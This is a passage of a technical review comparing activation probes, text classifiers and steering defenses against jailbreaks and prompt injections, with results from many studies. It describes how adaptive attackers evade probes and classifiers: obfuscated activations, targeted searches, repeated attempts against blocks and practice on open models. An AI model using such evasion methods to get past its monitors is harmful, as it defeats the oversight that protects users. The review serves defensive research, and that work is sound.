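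The judge is the same model that the probe monitors, so it is the most useful comparison in the table for separating the effect of reading activations from the effect of having a better model. The two performed almost equally on jailbreaks, but the probe caught nine times as many hidden injections. Part of that lead came from the judge's poor instructions. In a separate test on injections, where the judge saw three worked examples, the probe kept a smaller lead. It caught 68.2% of injections and flagged 3.4% of harmless prompts, while the judge caught 46.0% and flagged 3.5%.

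A probe can also use the judge's method. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify that message. The probe used the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system discarded the instruction before the model replied. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B.

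Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well as asking it to sort them into malicious and benign. Asking the model to classify seems to change its activations so that attacks from different sources are easier to separate from benign messages. Some of the errors in leave-one-dataset-out testing therefore come from how the probe obtains its activations, although the 4-point gain does not close the gap.

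### Iris Cyber Probe

The strongest recent result for probes comes from Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, a probe for detecting harmful cybersecurity work in long sessions where Beam acts as an agent, running commands and using tools. Iris has about 350,000 parameters and uses the activations of a single layer. It updates an internal state at each token, so its score can depend on anything earlier in the session.

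The researchers divided each session into segments, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labeled the segments by answering a long series of questions about Reflection's cybersecurity policy. Iris was trained on about a million labeled segments. The researchers compared it with three general-purpose language models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. These models received the policy as instructions and judged each segment together with what came before it.

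Each detector uses thresholds that flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of harmful items caught, then the percentage of harmless items flagged. The single requests come from CyberSecEval, a separate set of short cybersecurity prompts.

| Test | Iris | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, 5% setting | 93.1 / 10.83 | 72.7 / 7.21 | 60.6 / 5.11 |
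| Segments, 1% setting | 65.0 / 1.59 | 27.7 / 0.85 | 36.8 / 1.57 |
| Whole sessions, 5% setting | 94.1 / 5.44 | 92.6 / 5.85 | 90.7 / 5.27 |
| Whole sessions, 1% setting | 80.2 / 0.98 | 64.9 / 1.22 | 73.3 / 1.33 |
| Single requests, 5% setting | 78.7 / 5.73 | 75.5 / 2.93 | 76.7 / 3.33 |

Iris caught more harmful segments than GLM-5.3 Flash even when the two flagged almost the same share of harmless ones. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 65.0% of harmful segments and GLM caught 36.8%. The headline comparison, 93.1% for Iris against 72.7% for Kimi K3, exaggerates Iris's lead because Iris also flagged more harmless segments.

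At the 5% setting, Iris's lead nearly disappears when the task is to detect whether a session contains any harm. Iris is mainly better at locating the harmful part. That is valuable if the system should interrupt one reply and let the session continue, but it matters less to a company that reviews or closes the whole account. Most of Iris's false alarms occurred close to real harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless segments in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones, and the researchers thought many segments in the first group were mislabeled and actually harmful.

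On single requests, the text monitors did better at low false positive rates. Iris caught slightly more attacks, but it flagged nearly twice as many harmless requests as either monitor in the table. The text monitors also flagged fewer ordinary programming sessions. Of 3,217 harmless sessions, Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% and Iris 0.56%, though Kimi K3 judged complete sessions while Iris had to score every token as the session progressed.

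Alfano and colleagues then tested Iris on recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts against Beam, and 1,282 of them (8.27%) succeeded. Iris flagged all but 87 of those, which would have cut the success rate to 0.56%. A persistent attacker would still have had some success, because Iris missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

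The replay shows that attacks which defeat a model's refusals don't automatically defeat a probe on the same model. But Shade had searched for attacks that worked on Beam and got no feedback from Iris, so the replay doesn't show how many attacks Shade would have found if Iris had been running. Gray Swan had also supplied some of Iris's training data, so the recorded attacks may have resembled that data more than a new attacker's would.

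### Whether the lead comes from activations or from training

Iris was trained on a million segments labeled under Reflection's policy, while the text monitors were given only a description of the policy. The same process labeled the test data, so Iris was trained to reproduce the kind of labels it was tested against. Alfano and colleagues did not fine-tune a text classifier on the same million segments, which would have been the natural way to test whether Iris's lead came from using activations.

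Their other experiments suggest that the training data mattered a lot. When they trained Iris only on synthetic attacks, it scored 0.698 on real and purchased sessions. This score is a version of AUC that counts only false positive rates below 10%, and 0.5 is chance. With a similar amount of training data drawn from all the sources, the score rose to 0.836, while the score on synthetic attacks barely changed. Labeling each segment also mattered. Probes trained on one label per session scored between 0.60 and 0.65 at finding harmful requests, compared with about 0.90 for probes trained on segment labels.

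The design of the probe mattered about as much as the choice between activations and text. On the same measure, Iris scored 0.884 at detecting harmful segments. A probe without memory scored 0.835, and one with a simple form of attention scored 0.786, barely above Kimi K3's 0.781. All three probes were trained on the same data and protected the same model.

Training both detectors on the same examples is a fairer way to isolate the value of activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares probes with a text classifier that uses only which words a prompt contains. Both were trained on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound harmful. On XSTest, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and the classifier reached 0.728. On prompts by other authors, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the classifier's fell to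 0.640.

The probes had therefore learned something beyond vocabulary, but less of it carried over to unfamiliar prompts than the first result suggested. A word-based classifier is also a weak baseline. Guan and colleagues found that a text classifier fine-tuned on similar data did slightly better than the probes on complete replies.

### Which disguises favor which detector

Probes can do better than a text classifier on encoded requests and less common languages when the classifier is less capable than the protected model, as in the OMNIGUARD tests. A capable language model acting as a judge does better on attacks that use stories, although the best probe designs in the Gemini study came close. In tests of injections hidden in outside material, a probe beat both Llama Guard and a judge with the same underlying model, but a small classifier built for injections beat the probe at a low false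 positive rate.

It is less clear which kind of defense detects more known jailbreaks. The Gemini probe's large lead mostly disappeared when the detectors had similar false positive rates on ordinary prompts. Fomin's probe beat Llama Guard, roughly tied with the judge and lost to Prompt Guard 2. Long inputs defeat any detector, whether a probe or a small language model, that misses a small amount of harmful text when it is surrounded by a large amount of harmless text.

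Harm can also be subtle without being disguised, as when a friendly reply gives dangerous advice. *AERIC* (2026) compares a small probe with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on such replies. Using activations from Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.714 on one dataset and 0.858 on another, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for the text classifier. The 95% intervals overlap on both datasets, and the text classifier scored slightly higher on the first by another measure of ranking. This is weak evidence that activations help with subtle harm, and AUC doesn't show which detector would catch more harmful replies at a particular false positive rate.

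Even a trivial change to the text can weaken a badly designed probe. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts, changing about three characters in each. A probe that used only the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of attacks without the errors and 85.4% with them, at a threshold that flagged 1% of error-free harmless prompts. The model usually still understood the misspelled request, so the probe clearly failed to benefit from the model's understanding.

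Typos reduced detection by 12 points because they changed the activations close to the misspelled word. A typo changed the direction of the activation at that word by 43–56°, but the change fell to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss in detection to 0.9 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message, so that the probe used activations a few tokens later, reduced it to 0.6 points.

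Probes had more trouble with errors spread through the whole message. With a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the full message lost 16.8 points, while the last-token probe lost 6.9. Probes that gave more weight to the most suspicious tokens lost about 3.8. David and colleagues show that a probe's resistance to even a simple disguise depends on which tokens it uses and how it combines them, but they do not compare these losses with those of a text classifier.

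## Whether either survives an attacker who targets it

Most results so far come from static tests. Miss rates are much higher in studies that use adaptive attacks, especially for simple probes. Few of these studies attack a text classifier equally hard, so the comparison is less settled than the probe results alone suggest.

### How a probe can miss what the model understands

A linear probe's score changes only when the activation moves along the direction of the probe's weight vector. An activation with 4,096 entries can move in 4,095 other independent directions without changing the score, and the model's later layers use many of them. The activation can therefore encode the meaning of a request in a form that later layers can act on but the probe does not detect.

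Suppose a model's activations have three entries, and its later layers produce a harmful answer whenever the entries add up to more than 3. Typical harmful requests have activations near (3, 1, 1), and typical harmless ones near (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A probe that checks only whether the first entry is above 2 classifies all of these correctly. But the entries of an input with the activation (0.5, 2.5, 2) add up to 5, the same as for a typical harmful request, so the model gives the harmful answer. The probe does not flag the input because its first entry is below 2.

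The training data would not have corrected this probe, because the first entry alone separated the two groups. A probe that added up all three entries could not be evaded in this example, because any input that scored below 3 would also fail to produce the harmful answer. A real probe is harder to evade when more of what the model needs for a harmful answer also raises the probe's score.

A linear probe uses one direction in a model's activations, and one experiment suggests roughly how many the model itself uses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, which they had told to answer only customer-service questions. They took cases where the model followed the injected instruction and replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average activation from cases where it had resisted. At layer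 24 of 36, this made the model resist 90.5% of the time. Changing the activation along only its main direction of variation made the model resist 33.3% of the time, and changing it along the eight main directions raised this to 81.0%.

A probe could also detect the injection at every layer with at least 80% accuracy, although replacing the activation had little effect at any layer up to the 18th. A probe can evidently rely on information that hardly affects the model's behavior at that layer and token.

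Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that some inputs keep a model's behavior harmful while making its activations look harmless to monitors. In one of their tests, more of a model's database queries were wrong when an attack hid from the monitors that it was writing them. Difficult tasks may need some of the same activations that monitors use, as in the version of the example where the probe adds up all three entries.

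Researchers in image recognition had met this problem years earlier. They built detectors for images altered to fool a classifier, and some of these detectors used the classifier's own activations. Other researchers then designed attacks against the detectors and got past them. The ten broken detection methods that NIST cites come from this work.

A text classifier is also a neural network, and it has blind spots for the same reason. Experiments are needed to show whether attackers find them harder to reach than those of an activation-based defense.

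### A probe and a text classifier under the same search

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, makes the most direct comparison. They protected Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with one safeguard at a time and ran a new automated search against each. The safeguards included two linear probes, an eight-billion-parameter text classifier, and a likelihood filter, which blocks improbable text as a perplexity filter does. They set the probes and the likelihood filter to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

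The table's first three columns of figures give the percentage of prompts that each safeguard blocked. The ready-made attack adds the same odd-looking text to every request. The targeted prompts are fluent, and the search found them against that specific safeguard. The last two columns give the attack success rate under this search and under a second search, in which a language model rewrote the requests.

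| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked | Ready-made attack blocked | Targeted prompts blocked | Attack success, first search | Attack success, second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
| Text classifier | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |

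The likelihood filter went from blocking everything to blocking nothing because the targeted prompts were fluent. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the targeted ones, and attackers did almost as well against it as against the unprotected model. The text classifier cut attack success from 74% to 3%.

The probe missed every targeted prompt by a wide margin. Its threshold was −5.2, and the highest score of any targeted prompt was −10.5. A developer would have to lower the threshold by more than five points to catch even one, but at −5.2 the probe already blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones.

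The text classifier did much worse against the second search, which raised attack success from 3% to 19% even though it tried a median of only 24 prompts per harmful request, compared with 720 for the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the classifier detected the jailbreak framing in the first search's prompts, whereas the second search reworded the request itself until it looked harmless.

They add that 81% of attempts still failed against the classifier. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so there is little sign that the classifier stopped anything in the second test. This comparison may slightly understate the classifier's effect. In the first test, each search against a safeguard continued from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model, which gave the attacker extra attempts. If the second test did the same, the 19% of attempts that succeeded against the classifier include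 some that would also have succeeded against the unprotected model after a longer search.

### What the probe blocked on a stronger model

The researchers retrained the probes for Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, and repeated the experiment. The new middle-layer probe blocked 49% of targeted prompts, which looks like a large improvement over the 0% on Vicuna.

Most of the improvement disappears when we look at which prompts the probe blocked. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, the search found prompts that evaded the probe for 52 of the 100 harmful requests and ran out of attempts on the other 48. Under attack, the unprotected model had given a harmful answer to only one of those 48, so blocking them achieved very little.

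A test that gave each safeguard the same 800 prompts, pooled from all the searches against Llama-2, confirms this. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of them, or 64%, but the protected model gave harmful answers to almost the same prompts as the unprotected one. Blocking a prompt adds little protection if the model would have refused it anyway.

### How far the comparison is fair

The setup favored the text classifier. It had eight billion parameters, which made it larger than the model it protected, though such classifiers are usually smaller. It checked both the prompt and the reply, while the probes used only the prompt. The probes were also simple linear ones that each used a single layer, whereas Anthropic's probe uses every layer.

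The classifier also faced a weaker search. The probes needed so little compute that the researchers could run them on every candidate prompt, which let the search favor prompts that evaded them from the start. Running the classifier that often would have taken too much compute, so they ran it only occasionally, on the most promising prompts. An attacker who ran it on every candidate might have raised the 3% considerably.

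The system failed to answer 26% of the harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones by topic, whether it used the classifier or the middle-layer probe, so a stricter threshold does not explain the classifier's lead on this set. On a second set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it failed to answer 35% with the classifier and 25% with the probe. All these figures include prompts that Vicuna refuses without any safeguard.

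The grading was noisy too. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and a human who checked 80 of its most confident decisions agreed with 79% of them. Errors at that rate could change the ranking of the weaker safeguards, but they can't account for the difference between 3% and 74%.

The experiment therefore shows that a simple probe can fail completely under a search that a text classifier mostly withstands. It is weak evidence about how a modern probe would compare with a classifier if both faced equally thorough searches.

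### Whether safeguards fail on the same requests

A probe that attackers can evade might still be useful alongside a text classifier if attackers cannot evade both at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 harmful requests got through each safeguard on Vicuna and computed the correlation for every pair of safeguards. For pairs that did not include the text classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and the highest was between the two probes.

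These correlations are weak evidence that the safeguards share blind spots, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Two independent runs of the same search against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly different one. Differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

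These correlations can't be used in the joint miss formula, which needs both detectors to judge the same prompt, because each safeguard faced prompts that the search had found against it alone. On 800 shared prompts for Vicuna, the text classifier blocked 786 and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The classifier missed only 14, too few to show much about whether the probe would catch attacks that evade a classifier. The second search got far more prompts past the classifier, but the study doesn't report how many of those the probe would have blocked.

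The researchers also attacked combinations of safeguards directly. With all seven in place, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.0% for the text classifier alone, a difference of two attempts in 300. Without the classifier, the other six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. If the combination had blocked every request that any of the six blocked separately, it would have let through 47%. The two probes together let through 75%, no better than the middle-layer probe alone.

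Testing the parts separately made the six-part system look safer than it was. The same happened on Llama-2, where the separate tests implied an attack success rate of 1.3%, but the attack on the combined system succeeded 6.3% of the time. A developer who wants to know how well a probe and a classifier work together has to attack the combined system.

### A targeted probe for prompt injections

Wen and colleagues tested a probe at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, where replacing the activation had changed the model's behavior most, so the probe should have been hard to evade. It caught every injection under five kinds of ordinary disguise, including misspelling and encoding, while a probe at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of injections written with digits in place of letters.

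In the next test, an attacker with full access to the model and the probe searched for a way to evade the probe. The table shows the share of injections that the probe and ProtectAI's small text classifier caught when each flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Before the attack | After an attack on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 24 | 100% | 47.5% |
| ProtectAI text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

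The probe's detection rate fell by more than half, even though the model still followed the injected instructions. Success against five disguises therefore poorly predicted performance under a targeted attack.

The result also shows that the attack exploited something specific to the probe, because a general change that made injections harder to recognize should have affected the text classifier too. This supports using both kinds of detector, and Wen and colleagues describe the probe as a complement to other defenses rather than a standalone defense. If the two detectors' misses on the attacked prompts were independent, both would miss 0.525 × 0.4 = 21% of those prompts, though together they would also flag up to 10% of harmless prompts.

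This experiment does not show that text classifiers resist attack better than probes, because the attack targeted only the probe. The classifier's detection rate changed little, but a search against the classifier might have lowered that rate just as much and left the probe's unchanged. An attacker who knew about both would look for prompts that evade both, and the experiment did not include such an attack.

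The test may also have been small. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which fits a test of 40 prompts. In that case, the classifier's change from 62.5% to 60% would be a difference of one prompt.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker in the injection study could compute the probe's exact score for any input. How much such results matter in practice depends on what an attacker can do with less information.

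If the model's weights and the probe are both public, an attacker can run an exact copy of the system. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) points out that if the monitor is also deterministic, so that the same input always gets the same score, any prompt that evades the copy will evade the original. The paper proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key in the activations, so an attacker can only build a copy with a guessed key. It covers attackers who prepare everything on their own copy, but not those who can also send prompts to the real monitor and see how it responds.

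Keeping a model's weights private protects probes more than text classifiers. An attacker can practice on a public text classifier, such as Llama Guard, and hope that the company's classifier has similar weaknesses. Practicing on a probe requires the protected model's activations, which outsiders cannot compute without the weights. This protection may be incomplete. Bakker and Louizos moved probes between model families, so an attacker might similarly be able to practice on an open model's activations. Their experiments did not include attacks, so we don't know whether evasion would transfer as well as detection did.

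Keeping the score secret offers limited protection. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the search used only whether the probe blocked each prompt, not its score, and still evaded the probe on Vicuna every time. However, the search had access to the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible replies, which chatbot users usually lack. It also needed hundreds of attempts for each harmful request, so a company that watches for accounts with many blocked variations of one request could stop many such searches before they succeeded.

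An attacker who can see which attempts are blocked can keep trying until one gets through, even if the blocks reveal nothing else. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a detector, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company can reduce this risk by limiting attempts, or by making a block look like an ordinary refusal so that the attacker cannot tell which part of the system to work on.

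Developers of probes do not claim that limited access solves the problem. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks." They recommend combining detectors with account-level measures, which can respond to a pattern of attempts even when some prompts get through.

### Retraining the probe

A defender can respond to evasion by adding the successful attacks to the probe's training data and retraining it. If only a few kinds of activation could evade the probe, it would soon learn to recognize them all. Bailey and colleagues alternated between attacking and retraining for more than 70 rounds, and the attacker found new activations that evaded the probe every time. Such activations seem to be common, as the geometry suggests when a probe uses few of the available directions.

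Attackers who can only write text have a harder task. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the strongest evasion attacks require changing the vectors that the model computes from the input text, which chatbot users cannot do. When Bailey and colleagues restricted the attacker to real text, evasion was only partial, though it still reduced detection by every probe they tested. Retraining might work better against attackers restricted in this way.

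In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models against a probe made of several linear boundaries, and kept updating the probe as the model changed. The resulting models gave few harmful answers under two standard attacks. One model started as a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and after training it resisted both attacks better than the original Llama 3 did. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and warn that it can't establish security, because neither attack took the probe into account.

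### Using more layers

A detector that uses several layers should be harder to evade, because an attacker who makes one layer's activations look harmless may leave signs of the attack in the others. Two studies from 2026 tested this with attackers who knew the defense.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first attacked four earlier detectors that use a model's internal signals. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detectors caught between 0% and 28% of targeted attacks on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B. HiddenDetect, one of the four, combines several layers but caught only 4% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B, so adding layers is evidently not enough if the detector reduces them to a single similarity score.

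Their own detector compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the list positions of the ten closest harmless ones. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, the average is (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5. If ten harmful prompts are closer, the harmless ones take positions 11 to 20 and the average is 15.5. A second program, trained on the series of layer averages that harmless prompts produce, flags any series that looks unusual.

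Against an attack designed for it, this detector caught 76% of attempts on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. The researchers estimate the share of attempts that both evaded detection and got a harmful answer:

undetected success = attack success × (1 − detection rate)

For Llama-2, this is 0.72 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.17, and for Vicuna it is 0.13. The four earlier detectors averaged 0.60 and 0.88. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the detector catches successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones. If it mostly catches unsuccessful ones, the real figure is higher.

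Some of the resistance may come from how hard it is to search for attacks that evade this detector. Its score depends on positions in a list, which change in jumps, so the researchers' attack had to use a smoother approximation of the score. An attacker with a better approximation might get more attacks through.

Derya and Sunar built their detector after breaking an earlier one, JBShield, which had reported 0% attack success in some settings. An attack designed for JBShield succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. Their replacement uses three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. At each of these 15 points, it measures how closely the activation aligns with the model's refusal direction, the direction that best distinguishes prompts the model tends to refuse from those it answers. It then computes how far the 15 numbers are from the typical pattern for harmless prompts, d₊, and from the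 typical pattern for harmful ones, d₋, and uses the smaller distance as the score:

score = min(d₊, d₋)

A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. A plain harmful request gets a low score because it closely resembles the harmful group, so the detector lets it through for the model to refuse. The detector is meant to catch prompts that weaken the refusal without making the activations look fully harmless.

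An attacker who knew everything about the detector succeeded on 7 of 100 harmful requests, after about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield had needed. With 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar argue that the detector resists attack because the attacker's two aims conflict. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to weaken the model's refusal, but this disturbs the alignment that the prompt has to keep to look harmless at all 15 points. They do not attribute the resistance to the number of measurements, since attackers have evaded detectors that use thousands.

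This is the strongest theoretical reason to think a probe could resist targeted attacks, because the detector uses something the attacker needs to change. A detector that looks for an abnormal combination of signals can also treat a partly weakened refusal as evidence of an attack, which answers Mishra and colleagues' objection that a probe's score can fall along with the model's inclination to refuse.

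The new detector resisted a targeted attack better than JBShield but caught fewer ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58% of one well-known kind and 72% of another, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%. Prompts that read naturally were the hardest for it to detect because their activations were close to those of harmless prompts.

Both studies used open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and in both the people who built the defense also designed the attack on it. The studies show that some activation defenses resist targeted attacks much better than others. But neither study ran an equally determined attack on a text classifier, so they don't show whether any activation defense resists such attacks better than a good classifier does.

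### Using the reply

A detector that keeps checking activations throughout the reply should also be harder to evade. The attacker controls the reply only through the prompt, and a harmful reply has to contain the harmful information in some form. The attacker therefore has to find a prompt that keeps the activations looking harmless for the whole reply, which may be hundreds of tokens long.

Bailey and colleagues found that probes on the reply were the best at detecting ordinary jailbreaks, but targeted attacks could evade them too. More recent evidence is scarce. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) saying that errors in the evaluation code had left its experimental results unsupported. Mitra had reported that a probe on the first few tokens of the reply stopped almost all attacks of a type that probes on the prompt missed. Kramár and colleagues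 tested probes only on prompts and named the reply as important future work. Anthropic's production probe scores the reply, but the people who attacked it faced a text classifier at the same time.

Text classifiers can also check the reply. The one in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment checked both the request and the reply, but the second search still got 58 harmful replies past both checks in 300 attempts.

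## Whether changing activations resists evasion better than detecting and blocking

A probe or a text classifier can only raise an alarm, after which the system blocks the request or the reply. Activation steering instead makes the model itself refuse. The simplest version adds a fixed vector to the activation h at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a refusal vector, usually the average activation for prompts the model refuses minus the average for prompts it answers, and α sets how strongly v changes the activations.

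Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the second entry of an activation is larger than the first. A jailbreak gives h = (3, 1), so the model answers it. Adding αv, with v = (−0.5, 1) and α = 2, changes the activation to (2, 3), and the model refuses. But the same addition changes a harmless request's activation from (2, 0.5) to (1, 2.5), so the model refuses that too.

Real models have the same problem. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports adding a refusal vector to every prompt on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Average attack success across seven kinds of jailbreak fell from roughly 50–80% to less than 1%. But Llama then answered only 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, and Gemma only 6%. Qwen still answered 72% of them, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%.

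### Steering behind a gate

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that steers only when the activations suggest a harmful request. It uses a second vector, c, which captures the main difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The method has three steps:

1. At one layer, project the activation onto c and compute the condition score, cos(h, proj_c h), where proj_c h = (c·h / c·c) c.
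2. Compare the score with a threshold θ.
3. If the score passes, set h′ = h + αv at the chosen layers for the rest of the computation. Otherwise, leave the activations alone.

For example, take c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. A harmful request with h = (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a score of 0.6, so the gate opens and the model gets the push toward refusal. If a disguise moves the activation to (1.5, 4), the score drops to 0.35. The gate stays shut, and the model handles the request as if it had no defense. (In practice, the researchers also pass the projection through a function that compresses large values.)

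An automated search sets the gate's layer, its threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. On one model, the gate opened when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048. The gate is therefore a simple detector fitted to examples, much like a linear probe.

CAST worked well on plain requests. It raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7% on a small Qwen model and from 19.3% to 83.3% on Hermes 2 Pro, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 2.2 and 1.4 points. However, the harmful prompts were not jailbreaks, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions that didn't resemble the harmful ones. As Balani and Panda showed for probes, such harmless prompts make detection look easier than it is.

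*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that the published code for CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. This leaves another gap, because a request can get through without triggering any steering if its harm becomes clear only as the model writes its reply, as with many split requests.

### What a missed request costs

Gated steering inherits the misses of its gate. If the gate misses a share m of attacks, the total attack success rate is:

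total = m × (success without steering) + (1 − m) × (success under steering)

Alotaibi and Ahmed's search succeeded against unprotected Vicuna 74% of the time. Suppose a gate misses 20% of such attacks and turns on steering for the rest, and 10% of attacks still succeed with steering on. Overall, 22.8% of attacks would succeed (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.10). If the system instead blocked the request whenever the same gate opened, only missed attacks could succeed, and the rate would be 14.8%.

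With the same gate and threshold, steering can therefore never reduce attack success more than blocking does, and it matches blocking only if it stops every attack the gate catches. Neither method stops an attack the gate misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes missed every targeted prompt on Vicuna, and with such a gate, attack success would be 74% whether the system steered or blocked.

The formula assumes that attacks the gate misses succeed as often as other attacks. The real totals are lower if the gate tends to miss garbled requests that the model can't answer, and higher if it tends to miss the most fluent ones.

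Steering could still be the better defense if its mistakes on harmless requests are milder. Blocking refuses every harmless request that the gate flags, but a steered model may still answer many of them. If so, a developer could lower the gate's threshold to catch more attacks. If that reduced the miss rate from 20% to 5%, the attack success rate under steering would be 0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.132, slightly better than blocking at the old threshold. The gain is limited because 10% of attacks would still succeed under steering even if the gate missed nothing.

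### Adjusting the push to the input

Later methods replace the on-off switch with a push that varies. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give a general formula:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

If g(h) is always 1, the steering is always on. CAST allows only 0 or 1. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), g(h) can take any value in between, so an input that looks slightly harmful is steered slightly.

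GAPS also decides separately for each entry of the activation whether to steer it. It steers an entry only if that entry reliably distinguishes bad from good examples and its current value looks more like the bad ones. On Gemma-3 4B, with a fixed limit on lost ability, toxic replies fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with scaled steering and 0.48% with GAPS added. These tests used prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, not jailbreaks, so they show that graded steering can be more precise but not that it is harder to evade.

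Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, designed a graded method for jailbreaks. It uses two vectors:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

The first vector pushes toward refusal, and its strength λᵣ increases as the activation moves away from the refusal side. The second pushes toward answering, and its strength λ꜀ is largest for inputs that look harmless. Removing the second vector reduced the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that Llama answered from 98% to 74% and barely changed Llama's resistance to jailbreaks.

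This design partly addresses Mishra and colleagues' concern about jailbreaks that weaken the model's tendency to refuse, because it pushes harder when that tendency is weaker. But an attacker who made the activation look harmless would increase λ꜀, which would counteract the push.

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

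AlphaSteer chooses Δ so that the push Δh is close to zero for harmless training prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Suppose harmless activations always have a second entry of 0 and typical harmful ones have a second entry of 2. If Δh equals r times half the second entry of h, then (3, 0) gets no push and (1, 2) gets a push of exactly r. A disguised harmful request at (1, 0.4) gets only a fifth of r. AlphaSteer has no threshold for an attacker to stay below, but an attacker can still weaken the defense by making a harmful request's activation look more like a harmless one.

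The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. The two studies had six of the seven in common.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Sheng and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| CAST | 58.0% | 65.9% | 32.7% | 27.0% |
| AdaSteer | 8.3% | 14.1% | – | – |
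| AlphaSteer | – | – | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Always-on refusal vector | – | – | 0% | 0.6% |

Both new methods did far better than CAST, but the studies report different results for CAST. Zhao and colleagues found that it barely helped on these two models and stopped none of the attacks written in cipher. They think its gate learned to tell plain harmful prompts from harmless ones and misses jailbreaks because they resemble harmless input. Sheng and colleagues found that CAST stopped 33% of the cipher attacks on Qwen and 80% on Gemma.

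With Sheng and colleagues' version of CAST, all three models also got every mathematics problem wrong. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the gate misclassified mathematics as harmful. Their gate may have opened more often than Zhao and colleagues', which would explain both the better defense and the wrong answers. But their steered models still answered nearly as many XSTest questions as the unsteered ones, so a looser threshold is probably not the whole explanation. At the least, CAST's performance depends heavily on how a developer sets up the gate.

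### An outside comparison

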